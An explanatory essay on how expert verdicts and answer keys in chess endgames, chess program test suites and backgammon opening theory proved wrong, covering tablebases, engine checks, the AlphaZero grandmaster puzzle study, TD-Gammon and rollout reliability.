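Corrections can be slow to reach textbooks. Reuben Fine's *Basic Chess Endings* (1941) gave as a basic rule that, without pawns, a player must generally be at least a rook ahead to win. The ending of two bishops against a knight contradicts this rule, because the bishops generally win with an advantage of only one bishop. The 2003 revised edition repeated the rule, twenty years after Thompson's result.

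Calling an ending a "general win" takes some judgement, even when a tablebase has settled every position. Stiller concedes that the term has no precise definition. It means that all "normal" starting positions are wins, excluding those where, say, White loses a piece at once. The percentage of winning positions doesn't replace this judgement, because White can often simply take a randomly placed piece, which inflates the figure. With a rook and knight against two knights, White to move wins 78% of all positions, but Stiller doesn't count the ending as a general win.

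Müller and Haworth write that it is "very seldom" that anyone overturns the verdict on a major cornerstone position, and that endgame theory is fairly stable compared with opening theory. There is good evidence for this. Alfred Crosskill claimed in 1864 that some wins with rook and bishop against rook need more than 50 moves, and Thompson's computer confirmed it. Alexey Troitzky showed the same for two knights against a pawn, and his analysis has held up very well against computers. Howard Staunton correctly judged in 1847 that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, but that a bishop and two knights normally don't.

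How often the textbooks were wrong depends on what one counts. Players meet most of the cornerstone positions in their games, so a wrong verdict loses someone a game and gets noticed. Most of the overturned verdicts in the table concern endings without pawns, and Stiller describes pawnless endings with six pieces as extremely rare in tournaments. The errors therefore affected few games, but a quiz drawn from the chapters on pawnless endings would have included them much more often. The famous case isn't a random sample either, because Roycroft picked an ending whose verdict he already doubted.

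Experts have also misjudged endings with pawns. Müller and Haworth, citing Timman, report that the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky thought White should always win with a rook against a bishop when a white pawn on a2 is blocked by a black pawn on a3. In fact, White wins 81% of these positions with White to move, but only 39% with Black to move. Timman had correctly worked out in 1981 where the black king is safe.

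### Wrong verdicts on single positions

An expert can also know the general theory but misjudge a particular position. In 1913 the composer F. Hey published an endgame study, a composed position with a stated task, and claimed that White wins if White moves first and that the game is a draw if Black does. A 1988 training book by August Livshits and Speelman reprinted the claim. Chess Mail's *Knight versus Bishop* points out that Black can draw whoever moves first. The Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh had found this result by working out which squares the two kings must occupy in answer to each other, and the tablebase gives the same result.

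This one faulty study is not enough to estimate how many of the thousands in print have faults, but it shows that two books can repeat a single opinion.

A specialist can also examine a position repeatedly and still misjudge it. In a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky, White had a rook and two pawns against a bishop and two pawns. Theory held that Black had a fortress, a set-up that White couldn't break as long as Black kept the white king out. Karsten Müller, a grandmaster and well-known endgame writer, had said this many times, including in 2007. Jonathan Hawkins pointed out in a 2012 book that White can win by exchanging a pair of pawns at the right moment. The exchange looks wrong because it leaves White with only one pawn and much still to do, but it leads to a six-piece ending that a tablebase shows is a win for White. White may need 50 more moves to win a decisive piece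 or pawn.

Müller and Haworth add that the engines of 2013 did not find this win either, so checking the textbook against an engine would have seemed to confirm its error. A strong engine is a useful second opinion, but it chooses moves by searching ahead and estimating, and a win that takes a long manoeuvre with no captures may lie beyond its search.

### Wins that players cannot carry out

Every strong player knows that a queen normally beats a rook. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Belle, a chess computer that used a tablebase to defend with the rook. He could have won within 31 moves, but after 45 he realised that he wouldn't win within the 50 allowed. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

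Practice against people had not prepared him for a defender that always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest. The problem also arises between human players. In 2001 Boris Gelfand and Peter Svidler reached a position in which the side with the queen could win in 13 moves, but they drew under the 50-move rule. Five years later two other leading grandmasters reached the same position with colours reversed and also drew.

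In these games the accepted verdict was right, but the players did not play well enough to achieve it. Asking the players for the correct result could have given a tester a perfect answer key. Using the results of their games as the key would have recorded won positions as draws, and using their play as an expert baseline would have set a low standard for a machine.

Experts sometimes play endgames very well. When Timman met Dragoljub Velimirović in 1979, their rook-and-bishop ending was a draw until Velimirović made a losing king move. Timman then needed 36 moves to force a decisive capture. Müller and Haworth calculate that over the next 35 moves, neither player lost more than nine moves in total through inaccuracies. Both had published analysis to draw on, and a grandmaster helped Timman during adjournments, so the game measures the play of prepared experts rather than what they could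 have found alone at the board. In a 2011 game against Gelfand, Vasyl Ivanchuk defended a difficult fortress and more than once found the only move that kept the draw.

Preparation helps little with the very longest wins. Nobody can memorise a 223-move win against every defence, and Stiller calls the analysis of such record positions "fairly impenetrable". The tablebase gives the right move each time, but not a reason that a player could apply to the next position.

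### Eight pieces

The full seven-piece endgame tables cover about 420 trillion positions. Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many, about 38,000 trillion. Lichess' *Op1* describes how Marc Bourzutschky, who had worked on seven-piece tables twenty years earlier, computed a subset of the eight-piece positions, those in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. In 2025 Niklas Fiekas began working with him to put the tables on Lichess, a free chess site. The tables take up 63 tebibytes, and the two men moved them across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

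The restriction saves work because neither of the two facing pawns can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending whose result is already known. If another pawn promotes without a capture, the facing pair remains, so the tables also cover the new position. Without the restriction, a builder would have to solve every ending that could arise from a promotion. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, that means 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would cut the number to eight but make some verdicts wrong, because players occasionally need to promote to a lesser piece.

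The new tables hold about 500 trillion eight-piece positions, only 1.3% of the total. Yet they cover roughly half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games, because every game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and at least one pair often survives. They leave out lopsided endings in which one side has only a pawn.

One of the solved positions comes from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, and Viktor Korchnoi, who would play for the title two years later. They drew, but White had a winning position. Lichess calls the win quite tricky even with an engine's help. Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson also drew a game in 2023 that White could have won. Bourzutschky and Fiekas solved that nine-piece position by extending the method to two facing pairs.

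In some endgames where White has a pawn on the edge of the board, Black can normally draw if his bishop can control the corner square where the pawn would promote. This rule of thumb is sound, but it failed in a game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky in 2000. Beliavsky had the right bishop, but White could have won.

Other results in the tables support the experts. They show that Garry Kasparov played a long win against Anatoly Karpov quite accurately in their 1990 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had exactly one drawing move in a famous ending from their 1984 match, and the tables confirm it. Lichess chose these games as illustrations, so they can't show how often grandmasters go wrong. Checking every such ending in a large collection of games against the tables would give a proper count.

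Lichess does not yet expect complete eight-piece tables. When a position has too many pieces for existing tables, testers usually have to rely on strong players or an engine for the right move, as the makers of chess test positions have done.

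## Chess test positions with a listed best move

Computer scientists used chess books to test programs on positions with too many pieces for a tablebase. They gave the program a position and a time limit, and counted how often it chose the move that a strong player had listed as best. These tests were early AI benchmarks with expert answer keys. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers used them to forecast a machine's place on the human rating scale, because machines seldom got to play the best humans.

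### The early test sets

Fred Reinfeld's *Win at Chess* (1945) has 300 positions, mostly from master games, in which a player can win by a short series of forcing moves. Benn and Kopec note in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* that Reinfeld did not collect the positions with computers in mind.

In 1982 Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published 24 positions to test both people and machines. Under the rules in Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the player has two minutes per position and may name up to four moves in order of preference. The listed move earns 1 point if ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/4 if fourth. According to Kopec's site, the test is a very reliable guide to a player's rating, but *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* argues that 24 positions are too few and that they cover only tactics and one type of pawn move.

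A tester can avoid the work of writing an answer key by taking every position from a collection of grandmaster games and counting the grandmaster's move as correct. Lang and Smith (1993) made two objections to this method in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*. Many positions have more than one correct move, so a program can lose marks for a good choice. The method also presumably can't test a player stronger than the grandmasters who played the games, because such a player loses marks whenever it improves on their moves.

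Kevin Lang and Warren Smith worked at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and described themselves as poor chess players. They scanned 5,551 positions from about 25 sources and copied the answers given there, rather than composing their own questions. They thought it too difficult to make a set that was large, free of errors and hard enough for the world's best players. Hans Berliner, Kopec and a colleague had tried to produce about 500 positions to a very high standard of accuracy, but stopped after about 20.

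Some of Lang and Smith's positions list a mistake instead of a best move, and the program passes if it plays anything else. This is an easier judgment for the expert, who can often be surer that one move is bad than that another is the best of thirty.

### Counting the faults

Chess players call an unintended second solution a "cook". Lang and Smith use the word for any unlisted move that leads to the same result as the listed one if both sides then play perfectly. Over the years, many programs run on the older sets had exposed 24 cooks and one wrong answer in *Win at Chess*, and one cook in the Bratko–Kopec test. Most of the cooks were harmless. If the listed move forces a quick checkmate and another move wins a knight, the knight capture is technically a cook, but Lang and Smith find it hard to take seriously.

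Lang and Smith also found six misprints in the books and 203 positions that occurred more than once in their collection. The recorded answers differed for four of these positions, two because of known cooks and two because of Lang and Smith's own typing mistakes, which suggested that they had mistyped at least 1% of the answers. The matching answers to the other repeated positions are weak evidence that those answers were right, since chess authors often copied from one another, and Reinfeld also copied from himself.

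Lang and Smith guessed that 2–3% of their questions were faulty in total, not counting the harmless cooks. They argued that this would matter little as long as no program could score 80%, because nearly all the lost marks would come from the program's own mistakes. They hoped that testers' reports would help them remove many of the errors by the time programs did better than that.

The argument holds for the program tested, the free GNU Chess, which scored 46% with a minute per position. It missed 2,996 questions. Even if 3% of all the questions were faulty and it missed every one of those, they would make up less than 6% of its misses. But the higher a program scores, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that could be errors in the answer key. Under the same assumptions, that share would be 15% for a program that scored 80%, and all of the misses for one that scored 97%.

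Faults are also easier to find in combinations than in positional questions. A combination ends in checkmate or a large gain of material, so anyone who doubts the answer can play it through. In a positional question, the listed move brings only a lasting advantage, such as better-placed pieces, and the answer depends more on the author's judgement. Lang and Smith gave GNU Chess fifteen times as long on some of their sets. Its score rose from 8 to 14 on 50 very hard combinations, but only from 48 to 53 on 144 questions about positional play, planning and endgames. They report these gains as 75% and 3.5%, which exaggerates the contrast because the first figure is a relative increase and the second is in percentage points. The first gain is 12 percentage points. The program may have lacked positional understanding, as Lang and Smith suppose, but it would also have gained little if some of the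 listed moves were not clearly best.

### Scores at the top of the scale

Deep Thought, a chess computer whose designers went on to build Deep Blue, solved 297 of 299 positions from Reinfeld's *Win at Chess*. Some people concluded that the set had become too easy for the best computers. A better machine could solve at most two more positions, although Deep Thought still had plenty of room to improve, as Garry Kasparov showed by beating it in both games of a 1989 match. Lang and Smith regarded the positions as a good test of sharp tactics, at which computers excel, but of little else.

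In 1991 J. B. Nielsen published another test, whose points were supposed to add up to roughly the program's rating. For 46 computers, the predictions had a standard deviation of about 80 points from the actual ratings, but the prediction for Deep Thought was 379 points too low. Lang and Smith suspected that the points worked only within a narrow range of strength. Some scales also have a built-in ceiling. One book of positional exercises equated a perfect score with a rating of 2760, about that of the world champion, so a program could not rate higher on its test however well it played.

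Programmers also used test positions to improve their programs. The makers of Socrates II, which won the Association for Computing Machinery's 1993 computer chess championship, adjusted its search to solve known problems faster. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* mentions a collection of 63,000 positions that developers were thought to have used to tune Deep Thought. Once developers have tuned a program on a test set, its score on that set is poor evidence of how well it plays other positions.

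### Eleven positions chosen to defeat computers

In July 1994 Marc-François Baudot posted a list called "11 tactical positions computers can't solve" to an internet newsgroup, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *The Nolot Suite*. Pierre Nolot had collected the positions from real games for a French chess magazine. He left a commercial chess computer running on the first position for 14 months, until a power failure stopped it. After seven and a half months it had chosen the listed move, but it evaluated White's position as worse and the move as only saving a draw, when the move wins.

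Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Thought's designers, soon ran the positions on its successor, Deep Thought 2, which examined about three million positions a second. Lejeune's *Nolot Position #8. No win?* reproduces Hsu's results and adds those of a 2021 engine running on one core of an old desktop processor. The table shows how long each took to find the listed move.

| Position | Deep Thought 2 (1994) | Desktop engine (2021) |
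|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | under a second |
| 2 | 2 minutes | under a second |
| 3 | not found in an hour | under a second |
| 4 | 3.8 hours | under a second |
| 5 | 4 hours | under a second |
| 6 | not found in an hour | under a second |
| 7 | 12 hours | under a second |
| 8 | preferred another move | 4 seconds |
| 9 | preferred another move | preferred another move |
| 10 | under 2 minutes | under a second |
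| 11 | 5 minutes | 1 second |

Deep Thought 2 found seven of the eleven moves, though often far too slowly for a real game. It might have solved positions 3 and 6 with more time.

Bruce Moreland, another chess programmer, also worked through the suite. He called positions 3, 6 and 9 "monsters" that nobody had solved, "if they aren't actually broken". Modern engines choose the listed move in positions 3 and 6 almost at once, but not in position 9. As long as no program could solve any of the three, test results could not distinguish a very hard position from a faulty one.

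### Position 9

The listed move in position 9 is a knight sacrifice on the square g5. In 2025 Corbit, in *Nolot5 the worst test position*, let Leela Chess Zero analyse the position for an hour. Engines usually express an advantage in pawns, so +1 means that White is about a pawn ahead. Leela gave these estimates:

| White's move | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Knight takes the pawn on h6 | +5.79 |
| Knight to f6 | +4.74 |
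| Bishop takes the pawn on h6 | +4.11 |
| Knight to g5 (listed) | +1.57 |

Corbit concludes that the listed answer is wrong and that the best move is to take the pawn with the knight, which the 2021 engine also chose.

In 1994 Deep Thought 2 moved the knight to f6 after nine minutes. Leela rates that move three pawns higher than the one listed in the answer key. Deep Thought 2 underrated the move, evaluating White as slightly worse at first and about half a pawn better after a longer search. Anyone who trusted the key would have counted one of the machine's better choices as a failure, and no engine at the time was strong enough to show the mistake.

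It is less certain that the listed move is a mistake in the strict sense. If White wins by force after either knight move, the capture on h6 is only a cook by Lang and Smith's definition, and the author merely missed a quicker win. A tablebase would settle this, but position 9 has 29 pieces, far too many for one. An engine can only estimate the result, and a deeper search might change its estimate.

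An engine's verdict therefore deserves more trust when it reports a large gap between two moves and people can check the lines behind it. In position 9 the gap is more than four pawns, different engines agree, and the main line wins material that a player can count, so Corbit is very likely right about the better move. When the gap is a fraction of a pawn, a longer search or another engine could easily reverse the order.

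Position 8 is such a case. The listed bishop sacrifice won the original game, but Hsu found a better defence for Black and doubted that the sacrifice was White's best move. Leela ranks it first, at +0.53, ahead of a quiet pawn move at +0.26, but Corbit guesses that both lead to a draw. A modern engine therefore gets the mark for this position without confirming that the sacrifice wins. In position 11, the listed rook sacrifice only draws, according to both Hsu and Corbit, although Leela estimates that every other move loses. An answer key that lists only moves doesn't show whether the best move wins or draws, and it wouldn't have shown that the chess computer chose the right move in position 1 for a mistaken reason.

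Corbit counts one defect in eleven, or 9%, and considers this better than the Strategic Test Suite, a later collection of positional questions that he helped check. The checkers ran the three strongest programs of the time for an hour on each proposed position and rejected the position if any program chose a different move from the proposed answer. They rejected at least as many positions as they kept. This filter removes many human errors, but it also removes any position where the human was right and a program was wrong, and it misses errors that the author shared with all three programs.

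Programmers have cleaned up *Win at Chess* too. Lejeune's *WAC cleaned and revised (201 positions)* discusses a version with about a third fewer positions than the original. Corbit describes as famous the original's error in position 230, where the listed rook sacrifice turned out only to draw. Lang and Smith hoped that stronger programs would expose the faults, and they largely have, but the corrected answers now depend on engine analysis.

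### Grandmasters marked by AlphaZero

In a later experiment, grandmasters took a test whose answers came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the test to study whether top players could learn ideas from a machine that plays better than they do.

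To find ideas worth teaching, Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's neural network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a set of weights, using as few of the numbers as possible, that gave the chosen line at least as high a total as the inferior ones at every step. They treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept.
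2. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. They kept the concept if the student then agreed with AlphaZero more often on new examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

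The positions that best illustrated a concept became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer. Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first and last sets.

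| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. The first result also illustrates Lang and Smith's objection to treating grandmasters' moves as correct. If the grandmasters' choices had been the answer key for the first 52 puzzles, AlphaZero would have scored 25%, even though it is a much stronger player than they are. Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for ideas foreign to human play, so the figure would be higher on ordinary positions.

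After the teaching, the grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With results this mixed, the usual formula gives at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than reported.

Even if the gain was real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. There was no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, and the later puzzles may have happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complicated, unnatural moves in general, although they think such experienced players are less prone to this than others. They call the study a proof of concept.

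Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, raises a different doubt, that a grandmaster may have missed a move because it was hard to calculate and not because the concept was new. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn one square, then retreated it to the same central square. The pawn's advance lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness, but it takes long calculation to see that it works here.

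The marks also depend on AlphaZero being right. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, only 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This helped them find advanced ideas, but it also means a program almost as strong would have disagreed with some of the answers. In some puzzles the grandmaster's move may have been as good as AlphaZero's, or better. Strong engines could test this by playing many games from each move, so that the results could be compared.

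## Backgammon opening moves

Since the early 1990s, backgammon players have compared moves using rollouts, in which a program plays thousands of games from each move with different dice. Players treat the move with the better average result as correct. Because of rollouts, experts gave up an opening play that nearly all of them had used. Ten years later, better programs led them to use it again for one of the three rolls it had applied to.

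Each player rolls two dice to move 15 checkers along a track of 24 points, in the opposite direction to the opponent. The first player to bring all their checkers home and take them off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start, but two or more checkers on the same point are safe and stop the opponent from landing there. A win before the opponent has taken off any checkers is a gammon and scores double, and either player may offer to double the stakes during the game. Players therefore compare moves by expected points, the average number of points won or lost per game.

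### Slotting and splitting

When the first roll is 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players normally use the larger number to bring a checker closer to home, but they disagree about the 1. Some slot, which means moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point and leaving it there alone. The 5-point is the most valuable point to hold early on, and after a 2-1 the player can cover the slotted checker with 28 of the 36 possible rolls if the opponent misses it. But 15 of the opponent's 36 rolls hit it and send it back 20 steps. Others split their two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point, which risks less but also gains less.

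Expert preference has shifted between splitting and slotting. According to *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006), players split for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Then chess masters and other newcomers to the New York games clubs developed a style based on building long blockades, and slotting became standard. For *In the Beginning* (Robertie, 1983), Bill Robertie, a former world champion, measured the agreement among 16 leading players, including himself, over four years of matches. They slotted every time with 2-1 and 5-1, and 98% of the time with 4-1.

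Most backgammon books, he noted, had called the two plays equally strong. One of the 16 players, Paul Magriel, had written in 1976 that slotting with a 5-1 was not necessarily better or worse than splitting. An answer key copied from the books would have accepted both plays, while one based on what experts did would have marked the split wrong.

The case for slotting rested largely on the success of the players who did it, but they may have won because they were better players. Later estimates put the two plays less than 0.01 points apart on a 2-1, a roll that a given player opens with about once in 30 games. Someone would need roughly 240,000 games with each play to tell a difference of 0.008 points from luck by results alone.

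### A program trained on experts and one trained on itself

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes two backgammon programs that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built to learn in different ways. He trained the first, Neurogammon, on a database of recorded expert games. Its neural network received the board position and measurements that experts consider important. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but it played only at a strong intermediate level.

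The second program, TD-Gammon, learned from games against itself. Its network estimated the chances that each side would win a single game or a gammon, and the program chose the move with the most expected points. The learning rule, called temporal-difference learning, works like this:

1. The network estimates the chances in the current position. Suppose it gives White a 60% chance of winning.
2. One move later, it gives White 50%.
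3. The program adjusts the network so that its estimate for the earlier position moves a little closer to 50%.
4. It also corrects the estimates for positions further back in the game, by an amount that shrinks with every step back.
5. When the game ends, the program uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

Only the final step brings in information from outside the network, and over many games that information spreads back to earlier positions. The rule does not depend on what an expert would play.

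TD-Gammon began with random moves, so its first games could last thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in a human game. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit, avoid being hit and build blocking points. A version given only the bare position matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made measurements, TD-Gammon became much stronger than any earlier program. Unlike the later Go program AlphaGo Zero, this version still used some human ideas about what matters in a position, but it did not copy human judgements about which move to play.

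Imitating experts may fall short because a program trained on their games could learn their mistakes. Tesauro wrote that over the previous 20 years, experts had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. Imitation may also be slower. *PureTD* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Wiering in which a program learned faster from self-play than from watching expert games.

TD-Gammon then played some of the best players in the world:

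| Version | Opponents | Games | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

Robertie concluded that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best. Forty games are too few to give such a precise figure. Even if every game were worth one point, luck would typically shift the total by about six points, and gammons and doubled stakes make the swings larger. His estimate must have rested mostly on his opinion of the program's moves. He found small errors in its endgames and its use of the doubling cube, but also new strategies that seemed better than the usual human ones. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, analysed dozens of its games and said its positional judgement was far better than his own.

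In 1997, Jellyfish, a commercial program of the same kind, played a longer match for large stakes, with 300 games against each of two top players. Woolsey reported in GammOnLine (2000) that it lost 58 points to Nack Ballard and won 58 from Mike Senkiewicz. Breaking even over 600 games is fair evidence that the program could compete with anyone, but its strength would have looked quite different depending on which half of the match one saw.

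### How far to trust a rollout

It is hard to judge individual moves from game results, so Woolsey and other analysts turned to rollouts. A rollout is an outside check on expert opinion, but a weaker one than a tablebase because it can be wrong.

The first source of error is luck. When Woolsey got an early program called Expert Backgammon, he had it play out every opening move 1,296 times. For a roll of 4-2, the results favoured an inferior move over the one everyone plays, making the 4-point. A rollout of more than 5,000 games showed this was a fluke. Later programs reduced the problem by playing more games and correcting for lucky rolls. *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, made with GNU Backgammon in 2006, used 46,656 games for each serious candidate, which brought the standard error below 0.001 points. The rollouts took more than seven months of computing.

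The second source of error is bad play by the program, which more games do not correct. Many of these mistakes cancel out when two moves lead to similar positions, because the program misplays both positions in the same way. Tesauro says that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it could still choose between moves that differed by much less.

The program's mistakes in a rollout cancel less well if the moves being compared lead to different kinds of game. A player whose slotted checker gets hit has three checkers far back, and is more likely to end up in a "back game", holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late hit. Early programs played back games badly. Suppose slotting leads to a back game in 5 more games out of every 100 than splitting does, and the program loses 0.2 points through bad play each time. A rollout would then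 undervalue the slot by 0.01 points, enough to reverse the order of two close moves however many games the program played.

Woolsey raised a broader version of this worry in GammOnLine. Players had learned from programs to value races and quick attacks more and long blockades less. He wondered whether this was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, with programs favouring the kinds of game they played well.

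### The split takes over

In 1992 Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*. It included a rollout by the program that favored splitting over slotting. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. According to Tesauro, by 1995 nearly everyone split with all three rolls, and slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

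Other programs seemed to confirm the verdict. In *ROLLOUTS OF OPENING MOVES FROM EXPERT BG(2.1)*, a player posting as chameleon (1994) passed on results from Expert Backgammon, with 27,216 games per move. Slotting came out behind by 0.040 points on a 2-1, 0.047 on a 4-1 and 0.065 on a 5-1. The post stressed that the statistical error was small, but someone replied that the program might just be bad at the kind of game slotting leads to.

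In the same list, Expert Backgammon ranked advancing both back checkers first for a 4-1, 0.023 points ahead of the ordinary split. Later programs put that move more than 0.03 points behind the split. With 27,216 games per move, luck would explain an error of only about 0.01 points, so most of the discrepancy probably came from flaws in the program's play.

Tesauro's most striking example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double 4, giving him four moves of four points each. He used two of the 4s to hit an opposing checker and secure a point, and the other two to extend his blockade. Three world-class commentators, Kent Goulding, Robertie and Ballard, approved of the play. TD-Gammon's top-rated play used the first two 4s the same way but the other two to advance a pair of back checkers. In its rollout,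 this play came out nearly 0.1 points ahead, a large margin for a single move.

The three approvals are weaker evidence than three independent votes, since the commentators probably saw Sylvester's move before judging it. But TD-Gammon also played the rollout that tested its own move. The rollout could have shown that its first choice was wrong, because thousands of games can expose a poor evaluation. If TD-Gammon regularly misplayed one of the resulting positions, though, the rollout would have repeated the mistake. Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result because they almost always trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts.

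### How complete the change was

Tesauro seems to have overstated both how long experts had favored slotting and how completely they abandoned it. He says that experts had slotted almost universally for 30 years, but Robertie's history suggests closer to 15 or 20. Slotting also continued after 1992. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, sampled about 2,500 games per roll from an online backgammon server between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. The players slotted 36% of the time with 2-1, 20% with 4-1 and 24% with 5-1. These were not tournament games, and some date from after opinion had begun to turn again, but such rates would be surprising if slotting had nearly died out.

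Woolsey was already more cautious than Tesauro in March 1995, the month Tesauro's article appeared. A player who had read the article asked online whether slotting was really inferior. Woolsey (1995) replied in *Opening Rolls* that slotting and splitting were about equal on a 2-1 in rollouts from three programs, while splitting was clearly better on a 4-1 and a bit better on a 5-1. He warned that a program weak in back games might undervalue slotting.

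Experts still disagreed five years later. Slayton (2000), in *opening 2-1 / 4-1*, found that two new books differed. The one by Woolsey and Hal Heinrich favoured the early split, while Robertie's slotted with a 2-1 in its first problem. Players who replied with rollout figures put the split 0.012 to 0.016 points ahead with a 2-1. Another player replied that most good players he knew slotted with a 2-1 anyway. He and some friends would slot with a 4-1 as a joke, then take the move back before picking up the dice.

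### The slot comes back, for one roll

In 2002 a new program, Snowie 4, rated slotting above splitting on a 2-1. The review *Snowie 4* says that its predecessors would not have favoured that play however many rollouts they ran. Snowie 4 was much better than they were at back games and at positions in which both sides have long blockades. Robertie later wrote that slotting gained value on all three rolls as programs improved at back games, but overtook splitting only on the 2-1.

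Rollouts over the years fit that account. The table shows the expected points from slotting minus those from splitting, so a positive number favours the slot. Gregg Cattanach posted the figures for 2000 in reply to Slayton, and the last row comes from eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)*, a set of rollouts by users of a commercial program.

| Rollouts | 2-1 | 4-1 | 5-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
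| Expert Backgammon, 1994 | −0.040 | −0.047 | −0.065 |
| Cattanach, 2000 | −0.012 | −0.031 | |
| GNU Backgammon, 2006 | +0.004 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| eXtreme Gammon, 2011–12 | +0.008 | −0.007 | −0.020 |

The last two rows are not quite comparable, because the eXtreme Gammon rollouts include the doubling cube and the GNU Backgammon rollouts don't. This may be why the gap on a 5-1 appears to widen again. The 4-1 result in the last row is also uncertain, because it comes from only 2,592 games per play and the program calculated an 80% chance that splitting was better. On the 2-1, with 46,656 games, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

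Robertie explains the pattern by where the other checker lands. With a 4-1 it reaches the 9-point, and 30 of the 36 possible next rolls then make a good blocking point, so the player has little reason to risk slotting. A 2-1 only brings it to the 11-point, where it helps much less, so slotting is worth the risk. Woolsey had given much the same explanation for the 4-1 in 1995.

The consensus that formed around TD-Gammon was therefore right about two rolls and probably wrong about the third. Suppose a test had asked for the best play with each roll, and eXtreme Gammon's answers are correct. A perfect player would have scored one out of three if the answer key followed expert practice in 1983, and two out of three if it followed the consensus that Tesauro described in 1995. Revising the 1983 key to match TD-Gammon would have corrected two answers but introduced an error on the 2-1, which the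 experts had played correctly.

The later programs made mistakes too. In one position described in the review of Snowie 4, the program's evaluation put a player's move 0.125 points behind its first choice. The program's choice gave up two of the 13 rolls that would have let a back checker advance, which a person could find by counting. Snowie 4's rollout then placed the player's move within 0.005 points of the best move and the program's first choice 0.084 points behind it. In another game, a commentator had defended a move against a rollout by the previous version, Snowie 3. Snowie 4's analysis supported the commentator's move, which a test using Snowie 3 as its answer key would have marked wrong.

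### Small errors and large ones

A rollout also estimates how many points a wrong move loses, which matters more here than the number of wrong answers. By eXtreme Gammon's figures, a player who slotted with all three rolls, as the experts did in 1983, would lose nothing on the 2-1, 0.007 points on the 4-1 and 0.020 on the 5-1. A test that only marks each answer right or wrong makes these small losses look like a serious failure.

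All 16 of Robertie's experts played an opening 5-2 by bringing two checkers down from the 13-point. Keith calls decades of expert opinion on this roll "dead wrong" because GNU Backgammon rated splitting the back checkers higher. The difference was 0.0055 points in GNU Backgammon's analysis and 0.014 in eXtreme Gammon's rollouts.

Experts made a much larger mistake with a 5-3, and corrected it without a strong program. In the 1970s nearly everyone used this roll to bring two checkers down from the 13-point, although Phillip Martyn argued in 1976 for making the 3-point instead. Jason Lester, a leading player, later switched to Martyn's play, Magriel soon followed, and by 1983 the experts in Robertie's survey chose it 65% of the time. eXtreme Gammon rates the older play 0.079 points worse, about ten times the gap between slotting and splitting on a 2-1. Perhaps people could notice this error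 because it was so much larger, although Robertie attributed the change to fashion.

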